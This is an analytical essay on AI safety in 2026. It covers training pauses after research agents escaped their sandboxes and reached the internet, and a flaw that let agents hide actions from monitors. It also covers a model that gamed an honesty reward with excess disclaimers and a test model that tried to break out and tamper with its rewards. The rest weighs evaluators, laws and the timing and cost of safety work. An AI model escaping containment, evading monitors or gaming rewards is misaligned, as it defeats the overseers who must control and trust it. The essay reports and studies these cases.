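The August repairs were incomplete. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents attack its defences, and some agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October.

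The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found more flaws. They disclosed in October that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

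The two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, or about 7% of a year. Suppose that AI had doubled OpenAI's pace of progress, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, and that all progress stopped during both pauses. The company's progress over the year would still be

2 × (340 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.86 times the old pace

The actual loss was probably different, because some work continued during the pauses and the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks. But pauses this short cannot offset much of such an acceleration.

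OpenAI would surely have done some of this anyway, because a company whose agents have broken into another business has to secure its computers, if only to limit lawsuits. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign and argued that pacing means giving safety work "enough time", however long that takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) doubted that market pressure would allow that, and listed four senior people in safety, ethics and related work who had recently left the company.

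### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued. The argument has some force, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the promise. Voluntary pledges are weakest when people most need them, because a company can withdraw a pledge once keeping it seems to be against its interests.

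Anthropic acted better in the same months than this suggests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in February the company's staff noticed Mythos Preview, then in training, addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and corrected the tasks that had caused the behavior.

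By spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassignment alongside the pauses that followed the summer's incidents, but Anthropic says it happened in early April.

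The date shows that a company paid for safety before any public embarrassment. Anthropic had commercial reasons too, since broken tasks produce a worse product and a model as capable as Mythos would attract thieves. These efforts still didn't cover tests run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened. Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. It had resumed most of this training by the end of August. Anthropic paused some training six months after withdrawing its promise to pause, which suggests that the promise had little to do with whether it would accept a short delay.

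Anthropic also tested whether its earlier checks had made a difference. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that previous models had cheated on, or could have, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better.

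This is unusually direct evidence that preparation matters, because the experiment compares versions of a model with and without the bad training. But it probably exaggerates the benefit of Anthropic's checks. All 80 tasks in the experiment allowed cheating, while the share of tasks with any kind of problem in April was a little over a tenth. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can make a model dangerous, but not how dangerous Anthropic's models would have been if nobody had removed the flawed tasks.

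### Evaluators inside the company

In 2023 Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He argued that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

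His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Elon Musk also backed the call. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

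Anthropic began to keep its commitment within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR employees publish. It can make them remove certain kinds of information, but they may tell the public whether they think a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

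*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company's books. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. METR is somewhat more independent financially. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

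METR's November assessments of Anthropic are an early indication of what such access can achieve. They came from an earlier arrangement, separate from the embedded team, that gave METR similarly deep access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so METR was clearly willing to publish findings inconvenient to the company.

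Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, ETV Bharat reports, by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the evaluators on the most important questions. McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stood against its own policy.

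None of this has visibly slowed Anthropic down. METR's assessment ran from mid-August to late October, spanning the weeks before and after Amodei's essay, and METR expected progress to keep accelerating by default. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, the last in September or October. Amodei can reply that he never proposed to halt training. But if pacing allows progress to double, outsiders need some other way to tell whether Anthropic is pacing itself. Anthropic could, for example, show its evaluators the schedule it would have followed without pacing.

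In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects good practices to spread through hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

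Altman's promise to match the evaluators is an example of a practice spreading, at least as a promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that even its best practices are far from adequate, so everyone could adopt them and still be unsafe.

### The accord, the laws and the talks with China

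In late September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It changed little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had made similar promises about two weeks earlier. It may have more effect on companies that had promised less, but Anthropic has already dropped a pledge of its own, and these companies could drop this one just as easily.

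Laws are harder to drop. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The threat of fines may influence later decisions, but it probably did not cause the August pauses. The Commission had only just gained its powers, and OpenAI attributed its pause to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities.

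California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for these companies. The state can enforce a developer's current framework, but it cannot require the framework to include very demanding commitments. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so Anthropic could lawfully remove its pledge less than two months after the law took effect.

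New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The Decoder describes the act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency measures, and notes that Anthropic supported all three. By June, though, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He wanted compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. None of the three state measures goes that far. Bills introduced in Congress after the summer's incidents include an AI Kill Switch Act.

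The United States and China also took steps in September towards further talks and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in the sort of crisis Barak describes, where one government has to guess what another's AI is doing. If rogue agents attacked a foreign power grid, the country they came from could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. The other side might not believe it, and a hotline would not limit what either country builds.

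A slowdown would need a deal that China had reason to accept. Plan A offers China an enforced tie. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. It is hard to see why China, which is behind, would agree to those terms unless it feared an AI disaster more than losing.

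### What crisis games can test

Governments can rehearse for a crisis. RAND ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, each based on one of five scenarios, such as "Cyber Surprise", "European Energy" and "Remote Control". In every scenario, AGI advances faster than governments can respond, and the players have to work out immediate and longer-term responses.

RAND then collected the players' views on what they thought they would have needed. They wanted new capabilities and "playbooks", meaning instructions agreed beforehand about who does what, for a period in which public trust, the economy and technical control over AI might all collapse.

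OpenAI's rule that staff must clear an alarm within 30 minutes or stop the activity is a small example of the playbooks RAND's players had requested by February. OpenAI announced the rule in August, after the attack. The players had identified a real need, but there is no sign that their requests led the company to act sooner.

An older series, *Intelligence Rising*, puts players in charge of rival AI developers and governments over several fictional years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Much of this resembles 2026, although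 the facilitators were summarising their experience rather than testing predictions.

Players in a game can discover that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre. The game cannot show how likely a crisis is, because its designers decide that one will happen. All of RAND's games begin with AI advancing faster than governance, so they provide no evidence about whether that will happen. Players also know that nobody will lose an election or a fortune because of their decisions, which probably makes it easier for them to cooperate or take risks.

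RAND ran 26 games, about five for each scenario, which is too few to compare scenarios reliably. Players asked what they lacked will almost always list something, so asking them doesn't test whether preparation helps. A more informative experiment would give a playbook to half the groups, chosen at random, and measure whether they responded faster or made fewer serious mistakes.

### Preparation or shock

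Incidents explain the timing of most of the changes in 2026. OpenAI could already monitor and isolate agents before July, but it extended these measures to much more of its research only after the attack. Even Amodei, who has worked on AI risk since 2016, mostly changed his policies in response to events. He cited the abilities of Mythos Preview when he asked for stronger laws in June, and the Hugging Face attack when he called for a slowdown in September.

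Preparation does more to explain what the companies could do once they wanted to act. OpenAI could expand its monitoring within weeks because it already had a working version. Anthropic could bring in METR quickly because METR had spent years learning to evaluate models and had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. If nobody had paid for that work earlier, the companies would probably have responded to the same shock more slowly and clumsily. This fits Milton Friedman's argument for having plans ready before a crisis. So far, though, companies have used only the less demanding parts of such plans, and nobody has accepted a delay of even one year.

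Anthropic's decisions in February and April are the main exceptions, since no public incident forced them, but they also protected its products. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is another partial exception. The company acted on its own test results, but a research model had reached the internet the same month. The evidence for preparation would be stronger if a company had delayed a profitable model for many months because of a test result, when nothing had recently gone wrong.

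## Whether safety work is worth more now or later

The monitoring that OpenAI had built before the Hugging Face attack proved useful afterwards, but early work is not always so useful. Anyone who tried in 2014 to prepare for the AI agents of 2026 had to guess what they would be like, and could easily have guessed wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord weighed the reasons for starting early and for waiting in "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk" (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group.

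### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting early

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how to prevent it. Suppose a researcher spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that regulation mattered more than technical work, or that ordinary AI developers would have done the same research anyway. If she had waited, she would have known more and could have chosen more useful work.

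Some work is more valuable if it comes early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, people lose less by finding out sooner. Someone who takes a degree at the start of a career can use it for longer. Recruits can bring in more recruits. Ord guesses that, until everyone who is easy to persuade has joined, an extra hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

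Research also has to start early if each step depends on the one before. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. If alignment depends on a long series of discoveries that build on each other, a huge effort in the final year would fail. Ord is least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

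Ord concluded that people in 2014 should mostly set directions, gain skills and build up the field, and leave most research on specific dangers for later decades. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much then as it would be later. A reader replied that a group which only talks about doing research will attract people who like talking about it. Ord had already made an exception for some early research, to attract support and to find out whether the danger was real.

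Ord's advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and some forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, it is already time for the specialist technical work that he wanted people to do last.

People can also save money and pay for more work later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that the money available to effective altruists, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, or more than sixfold in total. The paper still argues that funders should probably spend more now. It names the FTX Foundation as an important funder. The cryptocurrency company behind the foundation collapsed in November 2022, so much of the money the foundation had meant to give later never arrived.

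### Planning for more than one arrival date

Ord's advice is harder to follow without knowing when AI will arrive. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) addresses this problem by comparing AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. Only people working today can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have a chance to prepare for a late one.

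He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of research then adds ten times as much to that chance when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the numbers he needed. Their median answers were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival, and that a late arrival would leave time for ten times as much work in total. The value of work aimed at an early arrival, compared with work aimed at a late one, was therefore

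0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so the early case deserved more attention even though it was much less likely.

This calculation assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that adding 1% to the work done so far means 1% more at every later date. In that case only the amount people have already done matters. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on late arrival, which gives

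0.22 × 3 = 0.66

and makes work aimed at a late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between these results. He recommended a portfolio of separate efforts for different dates, with perhaps more effort on early arrival than people were making. He suspected that people avoid preparing for this because twenty years of their work will look foolish if AI doesn't come. The numbers cannot support much more than his recommendation, since only five to eight people estimated each one, and the first calculation gives 0.12 with all the lowest answers and 153 with all the highest.

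His early period runs to 2035. Someone who now thinks the two periods equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and the calculations would give 15 and 3, both in favour of early arrival. But the other numbers are out of date too. Much safety research now concerns the kind of language models that early arrival would probably involve, so people no longer neglect that case as they did in 2015.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord has since argued that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for one person's choice of what to do.

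### When waiting wins

Suppose advanced AI will arrive in either 2030 or 2040. A foundation can pay for a safety study in 2027, or save the money until 2032, when researchers will know more and the study will achieve twice as much. If AI arrives in 2030, the later study will come too late to help.

Let the 2027 study be worth 1, and let p be the chance that AI arrives in 2030. Waiting is then worth 2 × (1 − p). If p is 30%, waiting is worth 1.4 and the foundation should wait. If p is 60%, waiting is worth only 0.8 and the foundation should pay for the study now. The two choices are equal when

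2 × (1 − p) = 1, or p = 50%

so waiting wins whenever the chance of early arrival is below 50%.

This leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives early. Suppose the 2027 study counts c times as much in that case, and that waiting makes a study k times as effective. Waiting then wins if

p < (k − 1) ÷ (k − 1 + c)

| How effective a later study is | Waiting wins if early arrival is less likely than this (c = 1) | The same, if an early study counts ten times as much when AI arrives early (c = 10) |
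|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as effective | 20% | 2% |
| Twice as effective | 50% | 9% |
| Ten times as effective | 90% | 47% |

Ord's guess about specific research corresponds to the bottom row, but he was thinking of a danger decades away. Researchers can already experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, so a few more years of ordinary learning would probably improve their work by much less than tenfold. If waiting improves the work less, even a modest chance that dangerous systems arrive early is a good reason to act now.

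A large foundation would also run out of good studies to fund, so it would do better to divide its money. Suppose that four times as much work does twice as much good, and that p is 30%. If the foundation spends a share s of its money in 2027 and the rest in 2032, the expected benefit is

0.3 × √s + 0.7 × √(s + 2(1 − s))

This is highest when s is about 31%, so the foundation should spend almost a third of its money now. At the same odds, though, it should postpone a single study until 2032.

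### Leaving the research to AI

Waiting could make safety research far more than ten times as effective if AI did the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people might build an AI that can safely do every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could do that without help could also build this AI. People might manage it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly. They could also keep checking the AI's work as they went, without handing over control.

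Carlsmith mainly worries that human safety researchers would be too slow and too few during an intelligence explosion. In an earlier essay, "AI for AI safety", he argued that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to help safety keep up.

Human research today may turn out to be a small share of all the work done on alignment. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment for three years, and that AI systems then do as much work as 100,000 researchers for six months. The people contribute 3,000 years of research and the AI systems 50,000, so the human share is less than 6%. Such a small share would suggest that human research today hardly matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for drug discovery, because AI would soon overtake anyone searching for new drugs by hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait,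 since the technology will probably come late in an intelligence explosion.

Carlsmith thinks human work on safety matters a great deal in the years before AI can take over the research, and he fears that relying on future AI could make people complacent. But he accepts that some attempts to automate safety research will be premature, because the next model would have made the same work much easier. He does not say how researchers should divide their time between automating safety work and doing it themselves.

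### Work that AI would do too late

People cannot leave a problem to superintelligence if the problem arrives first. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a group that uses moderately capable AI to seize a country. The group would then control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to undo the coup.

Other problems are easier to solve before anyone has superintelligence. Countries are working out rules on autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many armed drones they build later. The power-sharing deal that MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to sign early is a clearer example. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning everything and its rival has an 80% chance. Both would probably prefer guaranteed shares of 20% and 80% to the gamble, because even the smaller share would be enormous and neither country would risk ending up with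 nothing. Once the race is over, the winner has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard for either country to make its promise believable.

Some tasks also take years, no matter how good the advice is. Governments have to negotiate treaties and train officials, and a politician who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office. AI researchers can influence companies today by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

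Early work, such as collecting the right data or working out which questions to ask, might also let AI start helping with a problem a few months sooner. That could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion.

Most of these examples concern politics and institutions. They are good reasons not to postpone governance, but they are less relevant to technical research, which a capable AI could do very quickly.

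### Whether people could trust AI with the research

The strongest reason to start technical research early is that people would need a way to trust the AI that did the work. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which agents do experimental alignment research after people have confirmed that the agents are not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents' own assurances would be weak evidence, so people would need other ways to check before handing over the work.

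Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are harder to check than others. The easiest to check is research whose success can be measured by a number, such as a test score, which includes much of the work that makes AI more capable. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of checking it through experiments and proofs. Conceptual research is hardest, because people can only think the arguments over, and in fields such as philosophy they often never agree.

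He would therefore automate experiments first, including experiments on how to check AI's work. Researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results. Success would suggest that people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. As these methods improved, people could safely delegate more of the conceptual work.

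A scheming AI would make all of this much harder. It might deliberately put errors into the research or do worse work than it could. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who expects only honest mistakes can check much less carefully than one who suspects the employee of trying to ruin the company. Scientists have rarely had to guard against sabotage by their colleagues.

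Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AI able to do alignment research at the highest level will not scheme, especially if it arrives soon and resembles current models. If it did scheme, people might detect and correct this. As a last resort, they could use a scheming AI only for research they could check very thoroughly, an idea he says "should scare us". His optimism about the first systems is reasonable, but people would need reliable tests to find out whether it was correct.

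Alignment research could still run out of time. Companies may automate capabilities research first because its results are easier to measure, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up capabilities research. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers would still have to hold back to give alignment research time to catch up.

Automated researchers can already correct some known faults, so the technical work that is hardest to postpone is developing tests for hidden aims and ways to check research that nobody fully understands. People need both before they can safely delegate the rest to automated researchers.

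### Hanson's claim that it is too early

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought even this sort of preparation was premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to help, and any field they founded would have been centuries early. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and useful work on a technology's problems usually starts once people have concrete designs to study.

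He made an exception for AI that might leap far ahead of everything else without warning, since people would then have no later chance to prepare. If such a leap were equally likely in any year and two centuries away on average, it would have a 0.5% chance of happening next year, which he agreed was high enough to justify doing something. But he thought such a leap was unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements.

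Hanson also argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that if an AI scheduling a firm's taxis stopped sending them where passengers wanted to go, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. He didn't expect one firm's loss of control to threaten others much, and thought liability insurance could cover the harm to bystanders. He would rather invest money now and pay for more analysis later.

Hanson's claim about timing has held up worst. He said that people should build a field only shortly before they need it, and in 2019 he said it was too early. AI researchers as a group now give even odds that machines will be able to do every task by 2042. If building a field takes ten years, people could wait until 2032 to prepare for an arrival in 2042, but they would have had to start in 2018 to prepare for one in 2028.

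Researchers also now have the concrete designs that Hanson wanted to wait for, so by his own standard there is plenty to work on. They can study real models that cheat, deceive and break into other companies' computers. Nobody could have run these experiments in 2014, so he was partly right about the past. But some early work proved useful after the designs changed. In 2017 researchers tested reinforcement learning from human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later used it to train chatbots.

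The attack on Hugging Face clearly shows that one company's loss of control can seriously threaten others. Insurance could pay for the damage from such a break-in, but it could not compensate anyone for extinction.

Hanson also worried that early alarm would teach the public to ignore later warnings. There is little sign of this so far, since investigations and new bills soon followed the incidents of 2026. It could still happen if the warnings continue for many years without a disaster.

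His doubts about a sudden leap have held up better. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their newest models within nine days, which looks more like the competitive market he expected than one system far ahead of the rest. But if AI keeps accelerating its own development, many small improvements could leave people almost as little time to prepare as a sudden leap would.

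## How much effort the risks justify

Someone who agrees that safety work should start now still has to decide how much effort it deserves. People who want to prioritize it usually give three reasons: the possible loss is enormous, few people work on preventing it, and more work would make a real difference. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the first two points briefly and infers that lowering the risk from superintelligence would have extremely high expected value.

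Effective altruists often combine the three reasons, which they call scale, neglectedness and tractability, in a product:

good done by an extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the effort. A million dollars adds 0.2% to an annual budget of $500 million, but only 0.0002% to one of $500 billion. The three are multiplied, so a huge and neglected problem deserves no money if nothing anyone does would help.

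### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. Many universities employ more people than that. The AI safety total was about 400 in 2022, so the field grew by roughly 40% a year.

The money is harder to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November, gives rough figures for each funder, many of them best guesses. Longview, which directs money for large donors, reported a total that rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, a pace of about $354 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Together these come to nearly half a billion dollars, though some may be counted twice because funders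 also give to one another. The sum leaves out Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave away about $1 billion for all causes in 2025, but the bulletin has no figure for its unpublished safety grants.

Large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI. If donors give $500 million and the companies spend $500 billion, safety gets one dollar for every thousand spent on data centres. The true ratio is less extreme, because developers also pay for their own safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring. They have given much less to outsiders. A fund that developers set up with philanthropies in late 2023 had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Safety makes up a larger share of published research, at 1–3% of AI publications according to an estimate quoted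 in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025).

### What removing a small risk is worth

A ratio of one to a thousand doesn't show how much would be enough. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to answer that in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), with the method governments use for road safety and air pollution. He uses the value that American agencies put on saving a life, about $10 million, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

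Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so this is more than a year's income. But it buys a better chance of living out forty years or more, and people could pay it gradually. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, Jones suggests that 5–10% of income a year could be reasonable, before any allowance for how well the spending works.

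That allowance is important because nobody expects safety work to remove the whole risk. The table shows the maximum value of a partial reduction.

| Share of a 1% risk removed | Worth to each person | Per year, over ten years | As a share of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100,000 | $10,000 | 11.8% |
| Half | $50,000 | $5,000 | 5.9% |
| A tenth | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1.2% |
| A hundredth | $1,000 | $100 | 0.12% |

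Even the amount in the last row comes to $34 billion a year across 340 million Americans, almost seventy times the half billion dollars from the three funders. This calculation doesn't show whether an extra $33 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk.

Jones compares this with the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a virus that killed about 0.3% of the people at risk. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size. But they could see that Covid was killing people, and many doubt that AI will kill anyone.

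### Jones's range, and a problem with it

Jones estimates the best amount using a model in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In his main case, the risk is 1% and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention in each of those ten years.

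Changing one assumption at a time moves the justified spending between 5.9% of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 23.2%, if the risk is 2%. Halving either the risk or the value of a life gives 8.3%. Jones also ran ten million random combinations of assumptions. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or money did very little to reduce it.

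These percentages, from a draft of March 2025, look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In his model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. He seems to have compared the value of the lives saved with one year of lost consumption, though people would lose ten years of it. If all ten years are counted, the best spending in his main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

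The same correction makes 15.8% the right answer for a risk of 10%, because a risk ten times as large offsets a cost ten times as large. Some spending is worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.5%. So the conclusion depends much more on the size of the risk than Jones suggests. People who accept the 10% that AI researchers typically give can still defend very large budgets, although part of that 10% covers outcomes that people would survive. People who think the risk is 1% can justify spending only if safety work is more effective than Jones assumed. That is quite possible, because the first few billion dollars might achieve far more per dollar than the average over a whole year's GDP, which is about $29 trillion. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact right number.

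Growiec and Prettner call present underinvestment "colossal". They calculate that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to permanently give up at least 10% of its yearly consumption. But they assume that this payment removes the danger completely, so their figure is an upper limit on what safety is worth rather than a spending recommendation.

### The cost of waiting

Caution can also cost people the benefits of AI, including years of life. In an earlier model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, he supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

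value of a year of life < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for a typical American, and 10% ÷ 1% is 10, so they should start. As they grow richer, an extra television means less to them and an extra year means more, so the value of life climbs towards 10, and at that point they should stop.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the pleasure of extra consumption fades. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should continue for forty years, when they will consume 55 times as much. Their chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the pleasure fades faster, as in another standard economic formula, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio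 is only 5 and they should never start.

Medicine changes this because a cure for cancer doesn't lose its value as people get richer. It gives them more years to enjoy what they have. In later slides, Jones (2025) reports that even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, would build AI only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%, even if it brought growth of 30% a year. The two estimates of tolerable risk come from similar tools but differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

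Nick Bostrom takes the medical argument furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

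(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The 1,400 years are doing most of the work. If AI added only twenty years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for someone who values all years of life equally.

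| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

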